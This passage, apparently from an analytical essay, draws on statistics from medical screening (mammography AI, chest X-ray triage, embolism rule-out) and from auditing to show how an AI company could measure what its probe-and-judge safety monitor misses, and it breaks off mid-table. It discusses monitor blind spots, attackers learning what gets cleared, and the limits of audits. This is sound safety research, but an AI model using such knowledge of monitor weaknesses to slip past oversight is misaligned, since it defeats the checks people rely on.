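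A health service might instead ask how much worse its programme would become. Radiologists had already missed the 625 interval cancers, so clearing those scans would lose nothing more. The software would add 107 misses, lowering the programme's overall sensitivity from 76.7% to 75.3%. This small drop and the 9.4% miss rate are both correct, but the drop compares the software with the radiologists it would replace, while the miss rate compares it with all the cancers eventually found. For a company with no existing monitor, the miss rate is the relevant figure.

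Among the invasive interval cancers in the cleared scans, 39% were of the most aggressive grade, compared with 25% among those in the scans that the software ranked in the top 3%. The software also cleared some fairly obvious cases, since both radiologists had rated 12 of the 107 screen-detected cancers at least intermediate for suspicion.

Hovda and colleagues defined each threshold as a percentage of the scans they were studying, so the software cleared exactly the intended share. A screening programme has to fix its threshold before the scans arrive, so the share it clears can be quite different from the one intended, as happened in Sweden and Córdoba. The software's accuracy also varied with the make of X-ray machine, with an AUROC for all known cancers that ranged from 0.895 to 0.927 across four manufacturers.

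### A safety net for the radiologists in Germany

In the German PRAIM study, unlike the trials described so far, the software could prompt radiologists to reconsider their decisions. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 screening sites that used earlier versions of Vara. Using two thresholds, the software tagged about 57% of scans as normal and about 1.5% as highly suspicious, but radiologists still read all the scans. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious scan to be normal, the software showed an alert, pointed to the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

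This safety net appeared for 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their assessment of 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. An ordinary cascade can't make this correction, because its first stage has no influence once the second has decided. An AI company could do something similar by sending an exchange to a person or another judge whenever the probe scores it very high but the first judge clears it.

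Using software as an additional reader has rapidly diminishing returns. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in the British GEMINI study, software in this role sent 1,345 scans for further review, and doctors found 11 more cancers. A stricter threshold would have sent 896 scans, 449 fewer, and still led doctors to ten of the 11 cancers.

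AI-supported reading in PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for standard reading, and recalled slightly fewer women. The comparison is weaker than a randomised one because radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for scans tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan and reweighted the data to correct for this.

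Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if the software had cleared every scan it tagged as normal. Compared with standard reading, radiologists would have had 57% less to read, recalled 15% fewer women and found 17% more cancers. In the AI group, only 20 of 1,679 cancers (1.2%) were in scans tagged as normal. But that count includes only cancers that radiologists caught during the study, so the figure has the same weakness as Norway's 1.8%. They did not yet have data on interval cancers.

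The tag may also have made radiologists less thorough, which would make the 20 an undercount. In the control group, where radiologists worked without the AI viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software classed as normal, or 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. However, a difference this large could arise by chance about one time in 15, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could also have contributed. Even so, it is safer if reviewers who check a monitor's cleared items do not know what the monitor decided.

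### Counting the misses that clearing adds

Clearing scans loses some cancers but may help radiologists find others, because they read fewer scans and a larger share of those contain cancer. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, set out a way to add up these effects. In simplified notation, their calculation is

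additional misses = E − r × H

where E is the number of cancers in cleared scans that radiologists would have found, H is the number in the remaining scans that radiologists would ordinarily have missed, and r is the share of H that they now find because of the new arrangement.

They applied it to 114,229 mammograms from one American centre, including 864 from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. Mirai, an open-source program, scored the scans. The table compares two of its possible thresholds, with r set at 30%.

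| | Clearing 75% of scans | Clearing 36% of scans |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers in cleared scans | 223 | 49 |
| Of those, cancers radiologists had found (E) | 141 | 30 |
| Cancers radiologists had missed in the remaining scans (H) | 66 | 129 |
| Additional misses if r is 30% | 121 | −9, reported as zero |

At the looser threshold, only 0.26% of the cleared scans contained cancer, but those 223 cancers were 26% of the total.

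Bernstein and colleagues found this threshold with Youden's J, a common statistical rule that maximises the detection rate minus the false positive rate. The rule gives equal weight to a one-point rise in the miss rate and a one-point rise in the false positive rate, so it is a poor choice for a first stage. They present both thresholds as illustrations and do not recommend either.

The result for the stricter threshold depends heavily on r, which is a guess. If radiologists found none of the cancers they would otherwise have missed, clearing 36% of scans would add 30 misses. They would have to find 23% of those cancers to offset the added misses. Bernstein and colleagues propose measuring r by having radiologists read the same scans with and without a clearing stage.

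AITIC measured the combined effect directly. In Córdoba, E was 11, and radiologists working with the software found 54 cancers that standard reading had missed. They also missed 13 that standard reading had found, a loss the formula leaves out. The net result was 30 fewer missed cancers than under standard reading. But much of the gain may have come from the software's help with reading, so a programme that introduced only the clearing stage should not expect the same result.

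### What carries over to AI monitors

If a company tests its probe on dangerous exchanges that its judge or staff flagged, the result is equivalent to Norway's 1.8%. The exchanges that both would miss correspond to the interval cancers, and the probe may do far worse on them. A red team can supply some of these cases, because its members know what they were trying to obtain even when no monitor flags the exchange.

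A company can also copy the paired design by running its judge on every exchange for a while, including those the probe clears. AITIC found 252 cancers among 31,301 women, while the imaginary company, with a base rate of one in 100,000, would have to judge about 25 million exchanges to cover 252 dangerous ones. That is only two and a half days of traffic, but if the judge flagged 1% of harmless exchanges, it would produce about 250,000 false flags, and the company has no equivalent of a biopsy to sort them quickly and reliably.

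AITIC also supports the economic argument for cascades. A first stage that misses a few dangerous items can still be worth having if the money or attention it saves helps the second stage catch a larger number of additional ones. To check whether it does, the company has to compare complete systems. It should also count the first stage's misses separately, as the Córdoba figures allow for breast screening.

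The low error rates from medicine carry over much less well, because attackers, unlike tumours, adapt to the test. This year's miss rate in Córdoba is a reasonable guide to next year's as long as the machines and the population stay similar. But the imaginary company's miss rate could go from 3% to almost 100% for one kind of request within days if attackers find out what its monitor clears.

Screening programmes can also catch a cancer that the first scan missed, because most women return after about two years, and a doctor can often still treat it then. A company can't take back instructions for a weapon once a user has them, and it may never learn of the mistake. The Norwegian researchers could count the 625 cleared interval cancers because the women sought medical care.

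## Chest X-rays and blood clots: tests set to miss almost nothing

The breast screening studies mostly fixed the share of scans that software would clear, then counted the cancers it missed. Some chest X-ray studies instead fixed the detection rate first, then measured how many images the software could still clear. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2024) tried this on X-rays of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Two chest radiologists, who could not see the software's scores, labelled 1,231 images "remarkable", meaning that they showed at least one abnormal finding, and 730 "unremarkable".

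| Detection rate | Remarkable images missed | Unremarkable images cleared | Share of all images cleared | Lowest limit on misses with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98.0% | about 25 | 385 (52.7%) | 21% | 2.8% |
| 99.0% | about 12 | 344 (47.1%) | 18% | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | about 1 | 179 (24.5%) | 9% | 0.4% |

Going from 98% to 99% avoids about 13 misses, but radiologists must read 41 more unremarkable images, or about three per miss avoided. Going from 99% to 99.9% avoids another 11 misses but adds 165 images, or 15 per miss avoided. The number of extra images per miss rises because the lowest-scoring remarkable images have scores similar to those of many unremarkable ones, so a threshold low enough to catch one more of them also flags many unremarkable images.

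The strictest setting also rests on very little evidence, since one or two images determine the threshold. The last column of the table applies the binomial formula for calibration samples. One miss among 1,231 remarkable images is a detection rate of 99.9%, but it supports an upper limit of only 0.4% on the miss rate, not 0.1%.

Two readers with the same miss rate can also do different amounts of harm. Plesner and colleagues set the software to miss 158 remarkable images, as many as the hospitals' own radiology reports had missed. A radiologist then graded the misses without knowing which reader had made them. The software had 27 critical misses and the reports had 14, where a critical miss is one that calls for urgent steps such as phoning the patient's doctor. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024),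 Plesner explains that radiologists take the patient's clinical situation into account and the software does not. The software had to detect 95.4% of remarkable images to have no more critical misses than the reports, which detected 87.2%.

In an earlier study of 1,529 patients, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023) by Plesner, Müller and colleagues, the software detected 99.1% of abnormal images and cleared 28% of normal ones, compared with 47% at almost the same detection rate in the 2024 study. Much of the difference is probably due to how the studies defined an abnormal image. The 2023 software had to catch any abnormality, however harmless, while the 2024 study counted trivial findings as unremarkable.

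The normal images the software cleared in 2023 made up only 7.8% of all images, because most of the patients had an abnormality. Among outpatients, who are healthier, the figure was 11.6%, according to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*.

### One system, several error rates

The choice of denominator matters even more in a British study of 63,083 X-rays. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long silent trial at five hospital sites, in which software scored the images without affecting anyone's care. The software classed 12,422 X-rays (20%) as normal. The paper reports a sensitivity of 97% and a clinically significant miss rate of 0.05%, but the two figures describe different kinds of miss.

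Researchers compared the software's results with the radiologists' reports, which a language program had sorted into normal and abnormal. Roughly 750 of the X-rays that the software classed as normal had reports labelled abnormal. Experts reviewed these cases, found that the language program had mislabelled 412 of the reports, and judged that 31 of the rest were clinically significant misses.

| Misses counted | Divided by | Result |
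|---|---|---|
| About 750 X-rays with "abnormal" reports | All X-rays with "abnormal" reports | about 3% |
| About 750 X-rays with "abnormal" reports | All X-rays classed as normal by the software | 6% |
| 31 clinically significant misses | All X-rays classed as normal by the software | 0.25% |
| 31 clinically significant misses | All X-rays | 0.05% |

A hospital can use the 0.05% to predict how many patients the software would harm in a year, but the figure is a poor measure of how well the software detects serious disease. If 1% of the X-rays, or about 630, had a clinically significant finding, the software would have missed 5% of them. If 10% had one, it would have missed 0.5%. In the first case, software that cleared a fifth of X-rays at random would miss about 126 serious findings, but its "miss rate" would still be only 0.2% of all X-rays.

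A safety case should report the 31 misses as a fraction of the X-rays with clinically significant findings. It should also give the detection rate for all abnormalities, because whether a finding counts as significant depends on a reviewer's judgement. The 31 misses exclude any abnormality that both the software and the radiologist overlooked, since the experts reviewed only cases where the two disagreed.

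*Large-Scale Study on AI's Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* shows the same contrast in 14,057 outpatient cases. The software missed 1.1% of the cases with disease that needed action. Only about 29% of all cases had such disease, so the misses were 0.3% of the total.

### From a score to a blood test to a scan

For years, emergency doctors have used a cascade with an explicit limit on errors to rule out pulmonary embolism, in which a blood clot blocks an artery in the lungs. The symptoms, such as chest pain and breathlessness, have many other causes. A CT scan of the lung arteries can show whether there is a clot, but it exposes the patient to radiation and may reveal tiny clots for which treatment does more harm than good.

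The chain starts with the Wells score, which gives points for signs such as a fast pulse, a swollen leg, recent surgery or an earlier clot. The score is a poor test by itself. In one group of 2,477 emergency patients described in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, using a score below 2 to rule out an embolism would have missed 38% of the embolisms. Doctors therefore use the score only to decide who can take the second test, not to send anyone home.

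Patients with a score of 4 or less have a blood test for D-dimer, a substance that appears when the body breaks down a clot. In a Dutch study of 3,306 patients, the test had a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 56.9%, according to *Excluding pulmonary embolism in primary care using the Wells-rule*. If the result is normal, doctors stop looking for a clot. Patients with a raised D-dimer have a CT scan, and those who score above 4 have one without the blood test.

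*The diagnostic and therapeutic management of pulmonary embolism* (Van der Hulle, 2018) combined four studies of this chain, with 6,148 patients in total. The blood test let about a quarter of them skip the scan. Researchers followed the patients without a diagnosis for three months and counted new clots in the lungs or legs.

| How doctors ruled out an embolism | Patients followed | Clots within three months | Estimated failure rate |
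|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 4 or less, normal D-dimer, no scan | 1,583 | 7 | 0.71% |
| Score of 4 or less, raised D-dimer, normal scan | 1,792 | 14 | 0.85% |
| Score above 4, normal scan | 1,046 | 21 | 2.0% |
| All patients | 4,421 | 42 | 1.2% |

The estimates allow for differences among the four studies, so they do not exactly match the counts. The failure rate is the share of cleared patients who turn out to have a clot, or one minus the negative predictive value. It is different from the miss rate, which is the share of all clots that the chain missed. Doctors diagnosed 1,307 embolisms at the start, so if all 42 later clots were misses, the miss rate was about 3%.

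Three months of follow-up is a compromise, because it can count new clots as misses and overlook real misses. Eight of the 12 high-scoring patients whose clots appeared after the first month had active cancer, which promotes clotting, so some of those clots may have been new. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* (Roy, Moumneh and colleagues, 2023) states that about half of untreated embolisms recur within three months, which implies that the other half might never be counted.

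### How doctors chose an acceptable failure rate

No test for embolism is perfect, so doctors took the best one, pulmonary angiography, as their benchmark. It is an invasive X-ray examination in which a doctor threads a tube through the heart. Van der Hulle gives its three-month failure rate as 1.7%, and counts another diagnostic strategy as safe if its rate is no higher. The current American guideline, *Acute Pulmonary Embolism Guideline* (Creager and colleagues, 2026), puts the accepted failure rate at 2%.

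Dronkers, van der Hulle and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a tailored diagnostic standard for future diagnostic studies in pulmonary embolism*, proposed a limit that rises with the prevalence of embolism among the patients in a study. Geersing, Takada and colleagues (2022), in *Ruling out pulmonary embolism across different healthcare settings*, applied the proposal to 35,248 patients. The upper limit came to 1.86% where 7% of patients had an embolism and 1.95% where 24% did. Their figures fit the line

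limit = 1.82% + 0.0053 × prevalence

The limit rises because even a normal CT scan is less reliable in high-risk patients. Within three months of a normal scan, 6.3% of patients with a Wells score above 6 had a clot. Geersing and colleagues note that the proposal is meant for planning studies and that doctors have to set their own limits in practice.

The French trial *D-Dimer thresholds for diagnosis of pulmonary embolism based on a single question* (2025) used such a limit. Doctors asked only whether embolism was the most likely diagnosis. If it was not, they allowed a D-dimer level up to twice the usual threshold before ordering a scan. The researchers would call the strategy safe only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate was below 1.85%. They found no clots within three months among the patients whom doctors had cleared, and the upper end of the interval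 was 0.34%. Under this strategy, 32% of patients needed a scan, compared with 50% under the usual threshold.

The trial is weaker evidence about the miss rate. Doctors diagnosed 80 embolisms, and catching all 80 shows only that the miss rate is below 3.7%, with 95% confidence.

Planning such a trial also means allowing for related cases. For *MOdified DIagnostic strateGy to safely ruLe-out pulmonary embolism In the emergency depArtment*, researchers first calculated that they needed 857 patients, then raised the number to 1,234, mainly because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results. Red teams that write many variations of one attack need a similar correction.

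### When the disease is common or rare

A test's failure rate depends on who takes it. Doctors can calculate the effect with the negative likelihood ratio, which is the miss rate divided by the specificity:

odds of disease after a normal result = odds before the test × negative likelihood ratio

*Derivation and Validation of a 4-Level Clinical Pretest Probability Score* works backwards from a tolerable risk of 2%, or odds of about 0.0204. With a D-dimer threshold of 1,000 micrograms per litre, the likelihood ratio is 0.08, so the odds before the test can be at most 0.0204 / 0.08 = 0.255, a probability of about 20%. With the stricter age-adjusted threshold, the ratio is 0.01 and the highest acceptable probability is about 67%, which the researchers lowered to 65%. Doctors can therefore use a looser threshold for patients who are unlikely to have the disease. Creager and colleagues more cautiously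 recommend a scan for anyone with a probability above 50%, whatever their D-dimer level.

Geersing and colleagues studied PERC, a checklist that clears patients without a blood test. They found that a test's failure rate can rise even as the test misses less.

| Patients | Share with an embolism | Embolisms missed | Cleared patients with an embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came to the emergency department themselves | 7% | 4.3% | 1.1% |
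| Referred by a doctor | 20% | 2.4% | 6.0% |

The checklist missed a smaller share of embolisms among referred patients. But it also cleared fewer healthy people, and embolisms were more common, so a cleared patient was about five times as likely to have one. *The diagnostic performance of the YEARS and Pulmonary Embolism Graduated D-dimer algorithms* (Martens, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that two newer rules also exceeded the safety margin among patients with previous clots, 31% of whom had an embolism. Each rule missed two of 58 embolisms, which is too few for a precise estimate.

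The same limit is too easy to meet where the disease is rare. In the French trial, a failure rate of 1.85% would have meant missing about 21 of the 80 embolisms. Roy and colleagues describe another trial in which doctors diagnosed an embolism in only 1.5% of one group. Sending that whole group home untested would have produced a failure rate of about 1.5%, within the accepted 2%.

### What AI monitoring could copy

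An AI company could state a tolerable failure rate in advance, but it would have to limit the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous exchanges that the monitor clears. Dangerous exchanges are so rare that the company could meet a 2% limit on the share of cleared exchanges that are dangerous even with its monitor switched off. It could also copy the idea of a benchmark by requiring that the cascade's miss rate on a set of attacks be at most one percentage point higher than the judge's when the judge reads everything. This would limit the harm from adding a first stage, but a cascade with a poor judge could still pass.

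Choosing the number for a monitor is also harder. A patient faces both the risk of a missed clot and the risks of a needless scan, so a doctor can weigh the two on the patient's behalf. When a monitor misses a request for a weapon, the victims are strangers to the user and the company.

A fixed follow-up period has no good equivalent for chatbots. The French researchers had to estimate results for the 33 patients they couldn't follow up, but an AI company has no follow-up for almost all its users. Follow-up is more practical for AI agents that work on a company's own systems. The company could wait 90 days after each task and count every incident that investigators trace to an action the monitor cleared. As with embolisms, the count would include only harm that someone discovered, and a saboteur could wait longer than 90 days.

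The easiest practice to copy is letting the first test clear only low-risk cases. Suppose the imaginary company sends the riskiest-looking 2% of exchanges straight to the judge, and these include half of the dangerous ones. If the probe still misses 1% of the remaining dangerous exchanges, it misses 0.5% of all dangerous exchanges instead of 1%. The judge then reads about 690,000 exchanges a day instead of 500,000.

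But attackers, unlike patients with their Wells scores, would try to look low-risk, so the company should sort cases by features that are hard to fake, such as which tools an agent can use. It should also measure misses separately in the low-risk group. In *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism*, a study of 748 patients in primary care, the overall failure rate was 0.50%. All three missed embolisms were among the 134 patients whom only the relaxed D-dimer threshold had cleared, a failure rate of 2.24%.

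## Auditing what a cascade has cleared

Doctors learn of a missed embolism when the patient falls ill again. An AI company rarely gets such news, so it has to look for misses among the exchanges its monitor has cleared. If its staff read only the flagged exchanges, they will never see a miss, and the detection rate they measure will always be 100%. At the imaginary company, they would measure 100% whether the monitor caught 97 dangerous exchanges a day or got worse and caught only 50.

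Statisticians call this error verification bias. It arises when an item's chance of being checked depends on its test result. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate a milder form in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, using invented counts for 500 patients. In their example, a few patients with normal scans also have a biopsy.

| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
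|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers those biopsies found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers in the whole group | 67 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the patients with normal scans had one. Scaling both groups up to full size gives a detection rate of 67 out of 117, or 57%. The general formula is

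detection rate = F × p / (F × p + C × q)

where F and C are the numbers of flagged and cleared items, and p and q are the shares of checked items in each group that turn out to be dangerous.

The correction becomes unstable when checkers find few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, the corrected rate would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Finding a single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. A company that audits a good monitor will have the same problem, because a good monitor misses few cases.

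Facebook (2021) acknowledged the bias in its own hate speech statistics. Its "proactive rate", the share of removed posts that it found before any user reported them, was over 97%, but the company wrote that this rate does not show what the company misses. It prefers to track prevalence, which measures the hate speech that people still see.

### Reading cleared exchanges at random

About 3 dangerous exchanges hide among the nearly 10 million that the imaginary company clears each day. If staff read 10,000 random cleared exchanges a day, the number of misses they can expect to find in a year is

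365 × 10,000 × 3 / 9,994,900 ≈ 1.1

At one minute per exchange, this would take 21 people working eight hours every day, and they would still have a one-in-three chance of finding nothing all year.

If they find one, the company can use the confidence bound for calibration samples to say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 13 dangerous exchanges a day. Since it catches 97 a day, its miss rate would be at most 12%. If they read for three years and found three, that limit would fall to about 7%, still more than twice the true rate.

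Random reading is better at revealing a collapse in the cascade's performance. If the cascade began to miss 50 dangerous exchanges a day, staff would find one about every 20 days, even if nobody had thought of that kind of attack.

Social networks have a similar problem with posts that their classifiers leave up. Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, write that people can label only about 1,000 posts a day for each policy, while as few as one post in 100,000 may break it. On many days the labelers find no violations, so the network reports an upper limit on the violation rate instead of an estimate. If the roughly 30,000 labels from 30 days were a simple random sample with no violations, the limit would be about one in 10,000. At the imaginary company, that would allow 1,000 misses a day, ten times the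 number of dangerous exchanges that arrive.

### Auditors make mistakes too

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, show how labelling errors affect an audit at Pinterest. If θ is the true share of violations, r the labeller's detection rate and f the labeller's false positive rate, then

measured share = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

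When θ is tiny, the second term dominates. If the imaginary company's auditors wrongly call one harmless exchange in 10,000 dangerous, they will report about 365 false finds a year and one real one. Experts can easily reread all of these, but nobody rereads the dangerous exchanges that the auditors passed as harmless.

Those second misses can make an audit greatly overstate sensitivity. Most American laboratories that rescreened cervical smears after clearing them reported sensitivities well above 95%, according to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* (Renshaw, Brimo and Auger, 2009). Large blinded studies put the true figure at around 80%. Rescreening caught only about 30% of the abnormal smears among those cleared.

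Renshaw and colleagues measured the checkers as well. At a Canadian laboratory, staff gave 51,792 smears a quick look before the full screening. The quick readers did not know which smears would turn out to be abnormal, so the abnormal ones tested their sensitivity, s. The corrected miss rate of the full screening is then

corrected miss rate = observed miss rate / s

By this method, the laboratory's sensitivity was 85% in one period and 88% in the next.

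An AI company could measure s by mixing flagged exchanges, unmarked, into the auditors' pile. This might also keep the auditors alert, because people miss more positives when positives are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) recommends adjusting the share of positives among the practice cases on which labellers get feedback. The measurement of s could be misleading, though, because the flagged exchanges are dangers the monitor caught, and auditors may be worse at recognising the ones it missed.

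### Reading more where misses are likely

Staff can find more misses by concentrating on suspicious exchanges. Inverse probability weighting keeps the estimate fair, with each dangerous exchange they find counting as 1/π exchanges, where π is the probability that they would have read it:

estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ

Pinterest's system picks posts with a probability based on their views and a risk score, has a language model label them, and reweights the results. Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. In a simulation, it also narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrated the sample much more on high-scoring posts, made the interval almost three times as wide as it was with the plain score.

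The same problem would affect the imaginary company. Of its three daily misses, two are among the 495,000 exchanges that the probe escalated and the judge cleared, and one is among the 9.5 million that the probe cleared. If staff read 9,000 exchanges a day from the smaller group and 1,000 from the larger, they would find about 13 misses a year in the smaller group but only one every 26 years in the larger.

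In most years, the company would estimate two misses a day and overlook the probe's errors. In the rare year when staff found one of those errors, it would count as 9,500 misses, and the estimate would jump to about 28 a day. The estimates would average out to the correct figure over many years, even though almost every year's estimate would be wrong. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in tests of language models. Where sampling rarely reached the failures, reweighted estimates were far too low, or far too high when a failure turned up.

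The company could instead have its judge read a million of the probe's cleared exchanges a day. If the judge flagged 1% of them, staff would read 10,000 a day, as before, and could find up to 38 of the probe's misses a year. This would triple the judge's workload and would not reveal the two dangerous exchanges a day that the judge itself clears.

### Planting known cases

Airport security officers almost never see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into those of passengers' bags, and supervisors count how many the officers spot. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that officers at one European airport spotted 88% on average. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who spot too few must retrain and pass a test before they return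 to screening.

A company can send red-team exchanges through its live system and calculate

detection rate = planted exchanges flagged / planted exchanges sent

Planted exchanges give results quickly. With 100 a day, a rise in their miss rate from 3% to 50% would be obvious on the first day. They also test the software around the classifiers, where Anthropic found bugs that worked as jailbreaks. Planted cases can test auditors too. According to *Technological advances*, a review of cervical screening in Wales, at least two laboratories slipped known positive slides in among the cleared slides that staff were about to recheck.

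The results apply only to the kinds of danger that someone thought to plant, and only if the planted cases look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 of the airport's planted images. After correcting for how they chose the images, they found that 34% had visible flaws or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers who learn to spot the flaws will score better than they would against real weapons. Red-team requests may also have telltale wording, and a monitor trained on a team's earlier requests could learn to recognise it.

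### Elusion tests

Lawyers often use software to pick the relevant documents out of a huge collection and leave the rest unread. To check the result, they read a random sample of the unread documents and estimate elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant. Many once sampled 2,399 documents. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) explains that this is enough for a margin of error of two percentage points with 95% confidence.

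That margin is useless for rare dangers. A sample of 2,399 exchanges from the imaginary company's cleared traffic would contain no dangerous ones on 99.9% of days. With the monitor switched off, the sample would still contain none on 97.6% of days.

*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) identifies another flaw, this one in a rule known as "accept on zero". Reviewers stop if a sample of the unread documents contains no relevant ones. Otherwise they search further and draw a new sample. Each new sample is another chance for an inadequate search to pass by luck. If a sample has only a 5% chance of passing, and the extra searching barely improves the unread pile, the chance of at least one pass in ten tries is about 40%. A company that keeps adjusting its monitor until an audit finds nothing would make the same mistake.

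Lewis and colleagues propose a valid stopping rule. Before the search starts, reviewers collect a random sample of relevant documents from the whole collection. They then search until they have found a preset number of the sampled documents. With a sample of 14, they must find all 14 before they can stop with 95% confidence that they have found at least 80% of all the relevant documents. This follows from the same bound as for calibration samples, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 4.4%. Larger samples allow some misses: one in a sample of 22, two in 30 or 77 in 457. They cost more to collect, but usually save money because the search can stop sooner.

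Unlike elusion, this rule limits the share of relevant documents that reviewers miss, which is what a safety monitor needs. A company could lower its threshold until the cascade flagged all 14 dangerous exchanges in a random sample. But if one exchange in 100,000 were dangerous, staff would have to read about 1.4 million to find those 14, and the cascade could still miss 20% of dangerous exchanges.

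### Estimating what two readers both missed

When two readers judge the same cases, the overlap between their finds gives an estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to count animals from two rounds of trapping. In the Córdoba trial, where both strategies assessed every woman's scan, standard reading found 198 cancers, the AI strategy found 228, and 174 of these were the same. Standard reading thus found 76% of the AI strategy's cancers. If it found the same share of all cancers, the total was

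198 × 228 / 174 ≈ 259

The two strategies together found 252, so both missed about 7.

This estimate is almost certainly too low, because it assumes that standard reading was equally likely to find the cancers the AI strategy caught and the ones it missed. Faint tumours are hard for both radiologists and software to detect, and the Norwegian software did far worse on the cancers that radiologists had missed.

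The American mammograms that Bernstein and colleagues analysed make it possible to test the estimate, because the researchers knew which women developed cancer within a year. At the threshold that cleared 75% of scans, 575 cancers were in scans that the software retained and radiologists recalled. Another 66 were in scans that only the software would have caught, and 141 in scans that only the radiologists caught. The estimate for cancers missed by both is

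66 × 141 / 575 ≈ 16

The actual number was 82, five times as many. If the errors in Córdoba had overlapped as strongly, both strategies would have missed about 38 cancers instead of 7, and the AI strategy's miss rate would have been 21% instead of 12%.

Earlier results from Córdoba also suggest that 7 is too low. *Interval cancer in the Córdoba Breast Tomosynthesis Screening Trial (CBTST)* (Pulido-Carmona, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women after ordinary mammography and 0.93 after mammography with tomosynthesis. At those rates, the women in the later trial would have about 44 interval cancers after standard reading. The AI strategy may have caught some of these, and others were probably not visible yet, so 44 is not a direct estimate of the shared misses.

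The error could be much larger for a probe and a judge trained on the same data. Suppose that 1,000 dangerous exchanges arrive and both classifiers read all of them. In 100 cases, the attacker uses a disguise that never appeared in the training data, and both classifiers miss it. Of the other 900, both catch 873, only the probe catches 18 and only the judge catches 9. The estimate for dangers missed by both is

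18 × 9 / 873 ≈ 0.2

The true number is 100. The company would believe the probe misses 1% and the judge 2%, when they miss 10.9% and 11.8%.

The second reader should therefore fail for different reasons from the first. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested this with AI agents whose activity logs lost records during outages. Comparing the logs with the final state of the system, such as changed records and sent messages, gave a 95% confidence interval that contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable runs. Comparing two activity logs that failed in the same outages gave an interval that contained the true number in only 10. Those estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions, in runs of 316 to 353 actions, yet their intervals were typically less than four actions wide. A company that runs agents could compare its monitor's flags with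 an independent check of what the agents changed. The check would still miss harm that leaves no trace, such as a secret that an agent reads and passes on.

### Matching the audit to the claim

The claims in this table are ones that the imaginary company might want to make about its monitor.

| Claim | Audit that could support it |
|---|---|
| Most dangerous exchanges of a known kind still set off the monitor today | Planted cases of that kind, sent every day |
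| The cascade catches at least 99% of a known kind of attack | 299 independent, realistic planted cases, all caught |
| The probe clears few dangers that the judge would catch | The judge reads a random sample of what the probe cleared, and people check its flags |
| The cascade misses at most about a tenth of all dangerous exchanges | More than a year of random reading by auditors whose own miss rate is known |
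| The cascade misses at least a certain number of dangers | A two-reader estimate, if the readers tend to make the same mistakes |

No practical audit of cleared traffic could show that the company misses at most 0.1% of all dangerous exchanges. At that rate, one dangerous exchange would get through every ten days, so staff would have to read about 300 million cleared exchanges without finding a dangerous one. At 10,000 exchanges a day, that would take 82 years.

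## The cost of false alarms to users, operators and reviewers

False alarms are much easier to count than misses because they are all among the exchanges the monitor has flagged. The imaginary company's cascade flags 5,097 exchanges a day, and 97 of them are dangerous. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 1.9%, even though it flags only 0.05% of harmless exchanges.

A flag multiplies the odds of danger by 1,940 (the detection rate, 0.97, divided by the false positive rate, 0.0005), but those odds start at one in 100,000. The next table shows the same cascade at different base rates.

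| Base rate | Correct flags per day | False flags per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 970 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,700 | 4,995 | 66% |

A company that drives most attackers away will see its precision fall, although its monitor is as good as before.

A stricter limit on misses also lowers precision. To estimate how much, suppose the scores of dangerous and harmless exchanges follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the cascade's current error rates. Moving the threshold then has these effects.

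| Miss rate | False flags per day | Precision | Extra false flags per extra danger caught |
|---|---|---|---|
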